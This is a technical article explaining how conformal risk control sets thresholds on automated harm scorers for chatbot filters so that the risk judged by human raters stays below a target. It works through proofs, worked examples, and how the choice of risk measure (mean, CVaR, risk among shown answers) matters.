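# Safety thresholds with distribution-free risk guarantees when the automated harm scorer disagrees with human raters

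## What is promised, and what is needed to promise it

Distribution-free risk control is a family of statistical methods for setting a cut-off on an automated score so that some measured harm stays below a chosen level, whatever the distribution of the data. For example, a company that runs a public chatbot might use it to filter the chatbot's answers. A toxicity classifier scores each answer between 0 and 1, and the company shows the answer only if its score is below the cut-off. The company cares how toxic people would find the answers, but it relies on the classifier because it cannot have human raters read every answer first.

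Filters of this kind are common products. OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation* describes a service that returns harm scores with a generated answer, so that the developer can check the scores before showing the answer. The developer still has to choose the cut-off.

### Why 0.85 has no fixed meaning

If the company blocks everything that scores 0.85 or more, whether that threshold is strict or lax depends on what the score measures, and often nobody knows. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, the central work on this problem, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out that a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 could be very toxic at the office and acceptable in historical research. OpenAI defines its scores as the model's confidence that the content belongs to a category, not as how bad the content is, so a mildly rude remark can get a high score.

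The best-documented case is Perspective, a free toxicity scorer from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. It will stay in service only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue that its score doesn't correspond to any real-world quantity, including how common toxicity is, how severe it is, or how much annotators agree. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, a mixture that no real corpus resembles. The scores also changed between versions. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A company that kept the same cut-off would have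 been filtering different content, perhaps without knowing it.

Scorers also differ from one another. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave several language models the same moderation task on the same items, about 200 from each of seven safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Both are small open models, and the stronger models' errors were less lopsided, but we can still infer little about the right cut-off for one scorer from a cut-off that suits another.

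Hu reduced the calibration error of the general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6 with temperature scaling, which stretches a model's scores by a single parameter. This left every decision and the order of the confidence scores unchanged. That order may be wrong, because machine scores need not rise with human ratings. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, and Hartmann and colleagues report that it systematically misses hateful remarks that depend on background knowledge. If such a remark scores lower than the harmless sentence, every cut-off that lets the harmless sentence through also lets the hateful remark through.

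### The promise

An operator using risk control leaves the scorer unchanged and uses human ratings to find out how much harm gets past each possible cut-off.

The *harm scorer* is an automated model that gives each response y a score r_m(y), where a higher score means more harmful. The *human rating* r(y) is the harm score that people give the same response, for instance the average over several raters. The chatbot may show y only if r_m(y) is below the *threshold* λ. To choose λ, the company draws n prompts from the population it expects to serve, has the chatbot write several candidate responses to each, and pays people to rate them all. These prompts, responses and ratings form the *calibration set*.

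For a prompt x and a threshold λ, Chen and colleagues define the harm as the worst human rating among the candidates that pass:

r_λ(x) = max { r(y) : r_m(y) < λ }

If no candidate passes, the chatbot refuses and the harm is 0. Otherwise, the harm is the worst rating among the passing candidates, so the company can show any of them, such as the most informative, without exceeding that rating.

The *risk* R(λ) condenses these harms, over the whole population of prompts, into one number. The simplest choice is the mean. Chen and colleagues are mostly interested in CVaR, the average harm in the worst fraction of cases. The company then picks two numbers of its own. The *target level* α is the highest risk it will accept, and the *failure probability* δ is the chance it will accept that the calibration set misleads it. With λ̂ for the threshold computed from the calibration set, the promise reads:

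P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the company gets a threshold whose true risk is at most α.

This probability refers to the random draw of the calibration set. The function R is fixed, though unknown, but the threshold λ̂ is random because it depends on which prompts landed in the calibration set and how people rated the answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the limit fails only if we draw a bad calibration set, which happens with probability at most δ. If a hundred otherwise identical companies each drew their own calibration set with δ = 0.05, the expected number with a true risk above α would be at most five. No company could tell from its own calibration set whether its true risk was above α. The guarantee also does not limit the harm of any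 single answer, because R describes a population.

The high-probability promise is easy to confuse with a weaker-looking one, which bounds the risk only *on average over calibration sets*. For a risk that is a mean, this average promise is E[R(λ̂)] ≤ α. Suppose α = 0.10, and half of all possible calibration sets lead to a true risk of 0.02 and the other half to 0.18. The average is 0.10, so the average promise holds. But half of the companies run at nearly twice their target, and the high-probability promise fails for any δ below one half. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes the same point about prediction sets, where an average guarantee does not ensure, with high probability, that the stated level holds for the calibration set one actually has.

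The example is artificial, but the spread is real. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, calibrated a tumour-segmentation model on 1,000 images so that the share of tumour it missed would average at most 0.10. Over 1,000 random splits of the data the mean was 0.0987, as promised, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. If those figures follow a bell curve, some 45% of the splits came out above 0.10. (Part of that spread comes from measuring each result on only 781 test images.)

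Meeting the high-probability promise does not guarantee meeting the average one either. If harm runs from 0 to 1, then α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05 still allow an average risk of up to 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145, which is reached if the risk is 1 whenever the promise fails. The high-probability promise also needs more data. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the gap between the achieved risk and α shrinks in proportion to 1/n under the average promise but only 1/√n under the high-probability one, so a hundred times as many ratings narrows the gap a hundredfold in the first case and tenfold in the second. Even so, the high-probability promise seems the right one for a safety filter, because a company calibrates once and uses the resulting threshold, so a good average over calibration sets it never drew is of little use to it.

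### What the promise requires

Of the four assumptions, the one that matters most in practice is that the calibration and deployment prompts are independent draws from the same population. In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) call this requirement foundational for the whole family of methods. The population must include more than the prompts, because the harm r_λ(x) also depends on which language model writes the candidates and who rates them. A company that switches to a new model therefore changes the population even if its users send the same prompts.

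The scorer must also be fixed before the calibration ratings are used. If the company tuned the scorer on those ratings, it would fit those particular answers better than new ones, and the measured risk would be too low. The scorer must also stay fixed afterward. OpenAI plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration.

Ratings must have an upper bound. Without one, no sample of ordinary answers could rule out a rare answer bad enough to push the mean past α by itself. This is the easiest of the four conditions to satisfy, since whoever designs the rating scale can set a maximum.

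Finally, a refusal counts as zero harm. This makes every target reachable, because a chatbot that refuses everything has a risk of zero. It also means that the promise covers risk over all prompts, including refused ones, which a company can easily mistake for risk over answered prompts. If the chatbot refuses 90% of prompts and its answers to the rest have a mean rating of 0.4, the risk over all prompts is 0.04. Counting refusals as harmless is a convention, and users who needed an answer may dispute it.

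The main theorem of Chen and colleagues is asymptotic. The probability of success approaches at least 1 − δ as the calibration set size n grows, but the theorem gives no exact guarantee for, say, 500 prompts. It also assumes that the harms have a continuous distribution, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that scores every refusal as exactly zero. Chen and colleagues also give two more cautious versions that hold at any sample size but require stricter thresholds.

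The guarantee does not require the scorer to be accurate, a score of 0.85 to mean an 85% chance of anything, or the scores to correlate with human judgement. Chen and colleagues state that machine ratings may be arbitrarily misaligned with human ones, and they assume nothing about the language model. The guarantee holds because the risk is measured from human ratings, while the machine score only determines which answers pass. Even a scorer that returned random numbers would satisfy it, but the system would be less useful to the company because λ̂ would fall until hardly anything passed, unless the model's answers were mild to begin with.

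### Where the method comes from

The high-probability form of the promise is older than the average form. In the 1940s statisticians worked on tolerance regions, sets that contain, say, 90% of future observations with a probability of 99% over the data used to build them. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, turns any predictive model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, on average over calibration sets. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) returned to the high-probability form and extended it from missing the true answer to any loss that moves in one direction as the sets grow. They used the definition with α and δ given above and stressed that the guarantee holds regardless of the underlying model's quality. In *Learn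 then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) removed the one-direction condition by treating each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. *Conformal Risk Control* then extended the average promise from prediction sets to general losses, with a much simpler algorithm.

These methods chiefly bounded a mean. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, argued that a mean is not enough when the distribution of errors matters. They bounded the whole distribution of losses, which yields limits on quantiles and on CVaR. Zollo and colleagues applied this to language models as a way to choose among system prompts. For example, an organisation with 25 candidate prompts might want 95% confidence that the 80th percentile of toxicity stays at or below 0.125. The toxicity score may itself come from a model, in which case the guarantee applies to the model's scores rather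 than to human ratings. Chen and colleagues instead used the human rating as the loss and the machine score only as the quantity to threshold. They also derived a tighter bound for the single risk measure the operator chooses. Their experiments, however, used no human raters. They used scores from the toxicity classifier Detoxify in place of human ratings, and deliberately skewed retrained versions of Detoxify as the harm scorer.

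Later work has gone in two directions. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) achieved the average promise for CVaR, which *Conformal Risk Control* had left as an open question. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) dropped the assumption of a fixed population. Its method adjusts the threshold after every round, and its promise does not involve δ. Over T rounds, the CVaR of the harms that actually occurred exceeds α by at most a constant times 1/√T, even if an adversary chooses the data.

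## Why the guarantee survives a bad scorer

The proof of the high-probability guarantee is a few lines long and uses the scorer only to order the answers.

### Nested filters

Suppose the company considers nine thresholds, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and each defines a filter that passes every answer scoring below it. Any answer that passes the filter at 0.3 also passes the filter at 0.4. The filters are therefore nested, meaning each passes everything that the stricter ones pass, and perhaps more. This is true of any scorer. If the company replaced its toxicity classifier with a program that counted the commas in each answer, different answers would pass, but the filters would still be nested.

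Raising λ can add candidates to the passing set but cannot remove any, so a prompt's harm r_λ(x), the worst human rating in that set, either stays the same or goes up. The risk over the whole population therefore cannot fall, whether it is measured by the mean harm or by CVaR, the average of the worst tenth of harms.

The definition's use of the worst rating matters here because loosening the filter could otherwise reduce the harm. Suppose the company counted only the answer it would show, and always showed the most informative one that passed. For some prompt, a curt answer has a machine score of 0.2 and a human rating of 0.9, and a fuller answer has a machine score of 0.4 and a human rating of 0. At a threshold of 0.3, only the curt answer passes, and the harm is 0.9. At 0.5, both pass, the company shows the fuller one, and the harm drops to 0. Under the worst-rating definition, the harm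 is 0.9 at both thresholds.

### One threshold decides everything

For each threshold the company computes an upper confidence bound R̂⁺(λ) from its calibration ratings. At any single threshold chosen in advance, this bound satisfies

P(R(λ) ≤ R̂⁺(λ)) ≥ 1 − δ

The simplest bound for a mean harm between 0 and 1 is Hoeffding's, which adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the average harm in the calibration set. With 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.05 the margin is about 0.039. (Sharper bounds exist, and tail risk needs its own.) The company starts at the strictest threshold, moves up for as long as the bound stays at or below α, and keeps the last threshold before the first failure:

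λ̂ = max {λ : R̂⁺(λ′) ≤ α for every λ′ ≤ λ}

If even the strictest threshold fails, the chatbot refuses everything.

The company does not need to divide δ by nine to compensate for picking from nine bounds, even though each bound may be wrong with probability 5% and the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 45%.

Let λ° be the first threshold on the grid whose true risk exceeds α. (If there is none, every choice is safe.) Nobody knows which threshold this is, but it is a fixed number, because the population, the scorer and the grid do not depend on the calibration ratings. Say that α = 0.05 and the true risk is 0.04 at a threshold of 0.3 and 0.07 at 0.4, so that λ° = 0.4. A company that stops at 0.3 or below has kept its promise. To break it, the company must choose 0.4 or higher, and the rule allows this only if the bound at 0.4 came out at or below 0.05. Since the true risk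 there is 0.07, the bound at 0.4 must have been too low, which happens with probability at most δ. In symbols:

P(R(λ̂) > α) ≤ P(R̂⁺(λ°) ≤ α) ≤ P(R̂⁺(λ°) < R(λ°)) ≤ δ

Mistakes in the other eight bounds don't break the guarantee. If the bound at 0.2 is too low, the true risk there is still acceptable, and a bound that is too low at 0.7 matters only if the company has already moved past 0.4.

Bates and colleagues gave this argument for mean losses and a continuous range of thresholds, where λ° becomes the point at which the risk equals α. They say monotonicity lets them use a bound that is valid at each threshold separately, and that without it they would need a bound that holds at all thresholds simultaneously. On a finite grid, the proof does not need monotonicity. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, scans a fixed grid of 200 thresholds in order and stops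 at the first failure, and the proof requires no assumption about the shape of the risk. If the risk is monotone, no acceptable threshold lies beyond the first bad one, so the company misses nothing by stopping there.

It also lets Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, skip the scan and take the largest threshold whose bound meets the target α. This is safe with their bound, which rises whenever the average loss in the calibration set rises. It is less obviously safe with the bound that Chen and colleagues use, because that bound's margin depends on how spread out the harms are at each threshold. The bound could therefore rise above α and then fall back below it as the threshold increases, so Chen and colleagues' rule also checks every lower threshold.

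Chen and colleagues extend the argument from the mean to CVaR and similar measures. They assume the risk is continuous and strictly increasing in λ, but the grid version needs neither assumption. The last inequality in their printed proof should be ≤, not ≥. Their guarantee is asymptotic only because their confidence bound is. The selection step adds no further error.

No step of the argument uses the scorer's accuracy. A worse scorer changes λ° and which answers pass below it, but not the probability of choosing a threshold that is too high. This is why Chen and colleagues can allow the machine ratings to be "arbitrarily misaligned with human ratings".

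The guarantee doesn't depend on the scorer's training data either. Bates and colleagues point out that the scorer may have learned from a different distribution, provided that the calibration data and the later data share one. A classifier trained on newspaper comments can therefore filter a chatbot's replies without losing the guarantee. Similarly, *ReCIRC* (2026) adds a model that estimates how risk changes with the threshold for each input, and its guarantee holds on average however poor those estimates are.

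### Control on average

The average promise, E[R(λ̂)] ≤ α, has a simpler rule and an unrelated proof, both from Angelopoulos and colleagues. They write it for losses that shrink as λ grows. Turned round for harms that lie between 0 and 1 and grow with λ, the rule is to choose the largest λ for which

(n·R̂(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here R̂(λ) is the average harm in the calibration set, so n·R̂(λ) is the total harm. The rule adds one imaginary prompt with the worst possible harm and requires the average over all n + 1 prompts to stay within the target. The imaginary prompt stands in for the next user's prompt, which nobody has rated. With α = 0.05 and fewer than 19 calibration prompts, the imaginary prompt alone puts the average above the target, so the chatbot must refuse everything.

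Let L₁(λ), …, Lₙ(λ) be the harms of the calibration prompts and Lₙ₊₁(λ) the harm of the new prompt. Suppose an observer has human ratings for all n + 1 prompts and picks the largest threshold λ* at which the prompts' average harm is at most α.

1. The company's threshold λ̂ is never higher than λ*. The company assumed a harm of 1 for the new prompt and the true harm is at most 1, so any threshold that satisfies the company's rule also satisfies the observer's.
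2. Harm does not fall as the threshold rises, so Lₙ₊₁(λ̂) ≤ Lₙ₊₁(λ*).
3. The observer's threshold depends on the n + 1 prompts as a collection, regardless of which came last. Because the prompts are exchangeable, each of them is equally likely to be the new one. The expected harm of the new prompt at λ* is therefore the average harm of all n + 1 prompts at λ*, which is at most α by the observer's choice.

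Together these give E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α. The proof uses only symmetry between the old prompts and the new one, so it needs no confidence bounds and, again, no assumption about the scorer's accuracy.

Unlike the grid argument, this proof requires monotonicity, which it uses in the second step. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a non-monotone loss for which the rule produces an expected loss arbitrarily close to the worst possible, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) recovers guarantees for such losses by bounding how much the risk differs between an algorithm that sees n data points and a reference algorithm. A company that measures harm by the worst passing rating doesn't need this extension.

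*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to actions rather than text, using an AI agent that operates a mobile phone. A "guardian" model scores the risk of each tap or swipe the agent proposes, and the agent carries out the action only if the score is at or below a calibrated cut-off. The loss is 1 when a harmful action goes through and 0 otherwise. The paper correctly says that the resulting guarantee holds "regardless of the model's raw calibration quality". With α = 0.01, the rule limits harmful actions carried out to an average of 1% of all proposed actions, including those the agent never carried out, and not to 1% of autonomous actions, as the paper says.

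### Three scorers with the same risk

In the following example, the guarantee depends little on the scorer, though everything else depends on it heavily. A company collects one response to each of 999 prompts. People judge 100 harmful (rating 1) and 899 harmless (rating 0). The company wants the average promise with α = 0.05, counted over all prompts.

If k harmful answers pass the filter, the rule requires (k + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.05, so k can be at most 49. The company raises the threshold as far as it can without letting a fiftieth harmful answer through. (Under the high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.05, an exact binomial bound would allow 38.) The limit of 49 is the same for every scorer, but the number of harmless answers that pass depends on how the scorer ranks the answers.

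A perfect scorer gives every harmless answer a lower score than every harmful one, so all 899 harmless answers pass before the first harmful one. A random scorer spreads the harmful answers evenly, about one in every ten, so 49 of them pass along with about 441 harmless ones. A reversed scorer gives the harmful answers the lowest scores, so the company reaches its limit before any harmless answer passes.

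| Scorer | Answers shown | Harmful answers shown | Harmless answers refused | Harmful share of shown answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 948 | 49 | 0 | 5% |
| Random | about 490 | 49 | about 458 | 10% |
| Reversed | 49 | 49 | 899 | 100% |

All three meet the guarantee by the same margin. If the next prompt is added to the 999 and no two answers have the same score, the new answer is both shown and harmful exactly when it is among the 50 lowest-scoring harmful answers of the 1,000. Each of the 1,000 prompts is equally likely to be the new one, so this happens with probability 50/1,000, which is the target. This probability doesn't depend on how the scorer ranks the answers. The company therefore can't tell from its measured risk whether the scorer is any good, because the figure is about 0.05 in every case.

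Without a filter, 10% of the answers would have been harmful. With the reversed scorer, the chatbot refuses 95% of prompts, and every user who gets an answer gets a harmful one. The risk over all prompts still falls by half, to 5%, because each refusal counts as zero. The random scorer does no better than refusing half of all prompts at random, which the company could do without a scorer. The guarantee therefore holds for any scorer, but it limits only the share of all prompts that get a harmful answer. A company that wants to limit the harmful share of the answers it shows has to bound the risk among those answers, which is a different target and sometimes can't be met.

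The same pattern appears with scorers that are weak rather than fully reversed. Schirmer and colleagues tested monitors that flag wrong solutions to mathematics problems, with a calibrated cap on the share of correct solutions flagged by mistake. With the cap near 0.3, a monitor that used a dedicated verifier model caught over 90% of the wrong solutions. A monitor that used only the solving model's own token probabilities caught about half. *SCOPE* (2026) calibrated language models that judge which of two responses is better and abstain when unsure. With a target of 0.10, the average risk over 1,000 random splits of the data was at or below the target for every judge, and stronger judges had more of their verdicts accepted.

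The average risk can also be on target while the risk in some cases is much higher. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) calibrated models that confirm from surgical video whether a required safety view has been reached. The overall rate of false confirmations was between 0.099 and 0.101 for every scorer, almost exactly on target, but it was between 0.17 and 0.21 on the videos that experts disputed.

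A system can have a low harm rate and still be of little use. In the phone-agent tests of Feng and colleagues, GPT-5 without an added safeguard had a harm rate of 0.40% on a set of harmful tasks, compared with 4.37% for the calibrated system. But GPT-5 reached the right outcome in only 37.5% of the tasks, while the calibrated system did so in 79.8%. Feng and colleagues note that a system can trivially reach a near-zero harm rate by suppressing all action.

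### Trusting the score instead

An operator might skip the human ratings, treat the machine score as the probability that an answer is harmful, and show only answers that score below 0.05. Each shown answer then has less than a 5% chance of being harmful if the scorer is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 3% of the answers scoring 0.03 are harmful.

Suppose this operator uses the reversed scorer, and the 100 harmful answers all score below 0.05 while the 899 harmless ones all score above it. The filter then shows all the harmful answers and none of the harmless ones. From the scores, the operator would estimate the risk over all prompts at no more than 0.05 × 100/999, or about 0.005. The true risk is 0.10, twice the target and twenty times the estimate. The operator's data would not reveal the error, because all of it comes from the scorer. A company that used risk control with the same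 scorer would have stopped at 49 harmful answers, because its raters would have counted them.

The assumption of calibration often fails in milder ways. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy in specialised safety filters. The gap averaged 0.138 for the established model Qwen3Guard and 0.088 for their own model, which they designed partly to reduce it. They also found that moving the phrase "credit card details" within a prompt could reverse a filter's verdict.

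Low average calibration error does not make a scorer reliable either. Of the five general-purpose models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the smallest calibration error but missed the most harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B had a calibration error of only 0.03 on harmful items but 0.73 on benign ones.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) compares ways of deciding when to accept a language model's judgement of which of two summaries people would prefer. The target was for accepted judgements to agree with people at least 90% of the time. One method accepted every judgement to which GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 or more, and it met the target in 42.0% of runs over 1,000 random splits of the data. The paper's own method calibrated the thresholds on 500 human preferences, using a confidence bound with δ = 0.1. It met the target in 90.8% of runs, but accepted only 55.7% of judgements, compared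 with 89.6% for the first method. A third method also used the human preferences but had no confidence bound, and chose the threshold at which disagreement in the calibration set was just under 10%. With GPT-4 as the judge, it met the target in 47.5% of runs, so using human ratings without a margin for sampling error was only slightly better than trusting the model's confidence.

The face-value approach fails more often on some tasks than on others. Kotte found that heuristic rules for withholding answers missed their risk targets in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings, so they usually worked. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* with a target of 85% agreement, and trusting the stated confidence failed in every run on two of their four datasets. An operator without human ratings cannot know how often the approach will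 fail on its own task.

Jin and colleagues also report a result that is hard to reconcile with the theory. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, a calibrated method that used the judge's own probabilities as its confidence score missed the target in every run too, although it should have met it in about 90% of them. They attribute this to confidence scores that do not rise with human agreement, and they show that such scores occur. But the method tests its thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, and on a fixed grid that procedure is valid however the scores are ordered. A poor ordering should have made the method withhold more judgements, yet it accepted 58.6% of them in one set-up and 72.3% in another. It seems more likely that the procedure they ran differed from the one covered by the proof.

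## Choosing which harm to bound

The guarantee limits a single number, and the operator decides what that number measures. A target of 5% could mean that at most one prompt in twenty gets a harmful answer, that at most one harmful answer in twenty gets past the filter, or that at most one in twenty of the answers users see is harmful. The usual rule for setting the threshold does not work for all three.

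### The mean and the missed-detection rate

Mean harm over all prompts is the easiest risk to bound, and it suits an operator with a fixed limit on total harm. If the mean is at most 0.05, the expected total harm over a million prompts is at most 50,000 on the rating scale, however many the chatbot answers. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, recommend it for this purpose but note that a system can stay within the limit while showing a few comparatively risky answers.

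The *missed-detection rate* is the share of harmful answers that pass the filter. To use it, the operator has to choose the human rating above which an answer counts as harmful. Medical screening calls this rate the false negative rate, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) lists it among the risks that practitioners want to control. Raising the filter's threshold never reduces the number of harmful answers that pass, and it doesn't change the total number of harmful answers, so the rate is monotone. The usual rules therefore apply, with a calibration set that contains only harmful answers.

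The same filter can have a risk of 5% over all prompts and a missed-detection rate of 49%, as in the earlier example with three scorers, where 49 of the 100 harmful answers passed. The missed-detection rate stays the same if harmful answers become more common, provided that they remain of the same kind. This helps a vendor whose customers have very different users, but it is less useful to the customers themselves. If a chatbot's share of harmful answers rises from 1% to 30%, it would show thirty times as many of them at the same missed-detection rate.

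### Quantiles and the tail

In a mean, ten answers rated 0.1 weigh as much as one rated 1.0. Chen and colleagues argue that this is a poor fit for language models, because most answers are ordinary and the harm appears only in rare cases. They work with *distortion risk measures*, which are weighted averages of the quantiles of harm. The quantile at level p, written F⁻¹(p), is the smallest value x such that at least a fraction p of prompts have a harm of x or less. The risk is then

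R_ψ(F) = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(p) dψ(p)

where ψ spreads a total weight of 1 over the levels p between 0 and 1. Equal weight on all levels gives the mean. If all the weight sits on one level β, the result is the β-quantile, which finance calls *value-at-risk*. Equal weight on the levels from β to 1 gives CVaR, the average of the worst 1 − β of cases. Since raising λ never lowers the harm of any prompt, all of these are monotone in the threshold.

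Suppose people rate 1% of responses 1.0, 9% of them 0.2, and the rest 0. The mean is 0.01 × 1.0 + 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.028. The 90% quantile is 0, because 90% of the responses are rated 0. The worst tenth consists of all the responses with a positive rating, so CVaR over the worst tenth is 0.028/0.10 = 0.28.

| Risk measure | Value | A different set of ratings with the same value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.028 | Every response rated 0.028 |
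| 90% quantile | 0 | A tenth of responses rated 1.0, the rest 0 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 0.28 | A tenth of responses rated 0.28, the rest 0 |

The quantile does worst in this comparison. An operator who bounded the 90% quantile would see no difference between the mild system and one that gives every tenth user the most harmful answer possible. The quantile also changes sharply with the level chosen, from 0 at 90% to 0.2 at 91% and 1.0 at any level above 99%. Chen and colleagues object more generally that a quantile often understates tail risk because it ignores the more extreme quantiles. CVaR includes them but averages over them, so an operator cannot tell from a figure of 0.28 that one response in a hundred got the maximum rating. An operator who cares about that one response has to choose a smaller tail, such as the worst hundredth, where CVaR is 1.0.

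In the example, CVaR over the worst tenth of prompts is exactly ten times the mean. This happens whenever at least 90% of prompts have no harm; otherwise, CVaR is less than ten times the mean. So if the filter leaves fewer than one prompt in ten with any harm, a CVaR target of 0.28 and a mean target of 0.028 are equivalent limits on the true risk. When ratings are yes-or-no and harm is rare, choosing between CVaR and the mean therefore mostly changes the scale of the target.

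CVaR is more informative when small harms are common. If 99% of answers have a rating of 0.05 and 1% have a rating of 1.0, the mean is 0.0595, the same as if every answer were rated 0.0595. CVaR over the worst tenth of answers is 0.145 in the first case and 0.0595 in the second.

Refusals count as zero harm in CVaR too. A chatbot that refuses 95% of prompts and gives a maximally harmful answer to the other 5% has a CVaR over the worst 10% of responses of only 0.5.

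CVaR also has a second formula, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR_β = min over c of { c + E[(r_λ(x) − c)₊] / (1 − β) }

Here (r_λ(x) − c)₊ is the amount by which a prompt's harm exceeds c, or zero if it doesn't. In the example, any c from 0 to 0.2 gives the minimum of 0.28, while c = 0.3 gives 0.37. Once c is fixed, the formula is an ordinary average over all prompts, so the 2026 method of Chen and colleagues can update its threshold after every round. They also explain that the excess over T rounds shrinks as 1/√T, more slowly than the 1/T of comparable methods for the mean, because the events that determine CVaR are the ones an operator observes least often.

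### Harm among the answers users see

None of the risks so far limits the harmful share of the answers that users receive. To limit that share, the operator has to bound the *risk among shown answers*, which is the mean harm over the prompts that get an answer. It equals the mean harm over all prompts divided by the share of prompts answered.

This target is much harder to meet with a poor scorer. With 10% base harm and a target of 5%, a company with a random scorer could answer about half of all prompts if it bounded risk over all prompts, and about 5% of them if it bounded the missed-detection rate. If it bounded risk among shown answers it could answer none, because 10% of the shown answers would be harmful at every threshold. Kotte likewise concludes that with an uninformative score, refusing everything is the only valid rule when base harm exceeds the target. (Even a perfect scorer must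 then refuse a minimum share of prompts.)

The usual rule for choosing the threshold also fails for the ratio. When a higher threshold admits one more harmless answer, the harmful share of shown answers falls, and when it admits a harmful one, the share rises. The target can be written as a running total. With α = 0.20, each harmful answer shown subtracts 0.80 and each harmless one adds 0.20, so four harmless answers offset one harmful answer. The risk among shown answers is at most 20% exactly when the expected total is zero or more. As the threshold rises, the total can go up or down, depending on how the scorer has ordered the answers. The proof that the guarantee holds on average assumes that harm never falls as the threshold rises, so it doesn't cover this case.

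*LEC* (Linear Expectation Constraints, 2025) used this budget to limit the share of wrong answers among those a language model chooses to give. Its rule takes the highest threshold at which the calibration answers add at least 1 more to the budget than they take from it. The margin of 1 allows for the next, unseen answer. The paper claimed that the share of accepted answers that are wrong would then stay within the target, on average over calibration sets. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) disproved this with an exact counterexample. Both papers have the same lead author.

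In the counterexample the score is uniform between 0 and 1, and a lower score means more confidence. Answers that score below 0.10 are correct, those from 0.10 to 0.20 are wrong, those from 0.20 to 0.60 are correct, and those from 0.60 upward are wrong. The wrong share of accepted answers therefore crosses the 20% target three times:

| Threshold | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0% |
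| 0.125 | 20% |
| 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 20% |
| 0.60 | 16.7% |
| 0.625 | 20% |
| 1.00 | 50% |

The company has 25 calibration answers. Wang and colleagues went through all 3,276 ways to divide them among the four bands and added up the results in exact fractions. The rule refuses everything in about 54% of calibration sets. Averaged over all calibration sets, it accepts 25.97% of answers, and 20.80% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with a target of 20%.

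The cause is luck in the calibration set. About 7% of calibration sets contain no answers from the wrong band between 0.10 and 0.20, so a company with such a set will see some unsafe thresholds as safe. Because the rule checks every threshold and keeps the highest one that seems acceptable, it tends to select thresholds that look acceptable only by chance. Aldirawi and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which every threshold but the last has the same unacceptable risk and the calibration results at different thresholds are independent. If the target is 10%, the true risk is 20% and the calibration set has 100 prompts, each bad threshold has only a 0.23% chance of looking acceptable, but there is about a 90% chance that at least one of 1,000 bad thresholds will.

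An excess of 0.8 percentage points is small, and Wang and colleagues chose this counterexample from 33 combinations of distribution and sample size. It refutes the theorem but doesn't show that the rule is dangerous in practice. They also ran the rule on three question-answering datasets, with four models and five targets. The wrong share exceeded the target in 21 of the 60 combinations, but the lower end of a bootstrap interval was also above the target in only four, all on the TriviaQA dataset.

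The excess among accepted answers grows when the system refuses a lot. In the counterexample, the system exceeds the budget by only 0.0021 per prompt, but because it accepts 26% of answers, the excess among those answers is 0.8 percentage points. If it had accepted 2%, the same excess per prompt would have added more than ten points.

### Repairing the rule

One remedy is to lower the target by the maximum amount the expected loss could exceed it. Aldirawi and colleagues show that with m candidate thresholds and n calibration prompts, this excess is at most of order √(log m / n). For 100 thresholds, the bound is 0.056 with 1,000 prompts and 0.018 with 10,000. They also show that the excess reaches this order for some populations, so a better proof could not remove it. An operator with a target of 0.05 and 1,000 prompts would have nothing left after subtracting the bound. For risk among shown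 answers, the operator would have to subtract more, because that risk is calculated by dividing by the share of prompts answered.

Angelopoulos instead bounds the excess by how many places in the ranking the chosen threshold moves when one answer is removed from the data. If the scorer ranks answers reasonably well, the threshold should hardly move and the excess should be small. But the guarantee then depends on the quality of the scorer, which an operator who doubts the scorer wanted to avoid. Angelopoulos suggests estimating the movement by resampling the data, but Wang and colleagues object that this estimate has no general finite-sample guarantee.

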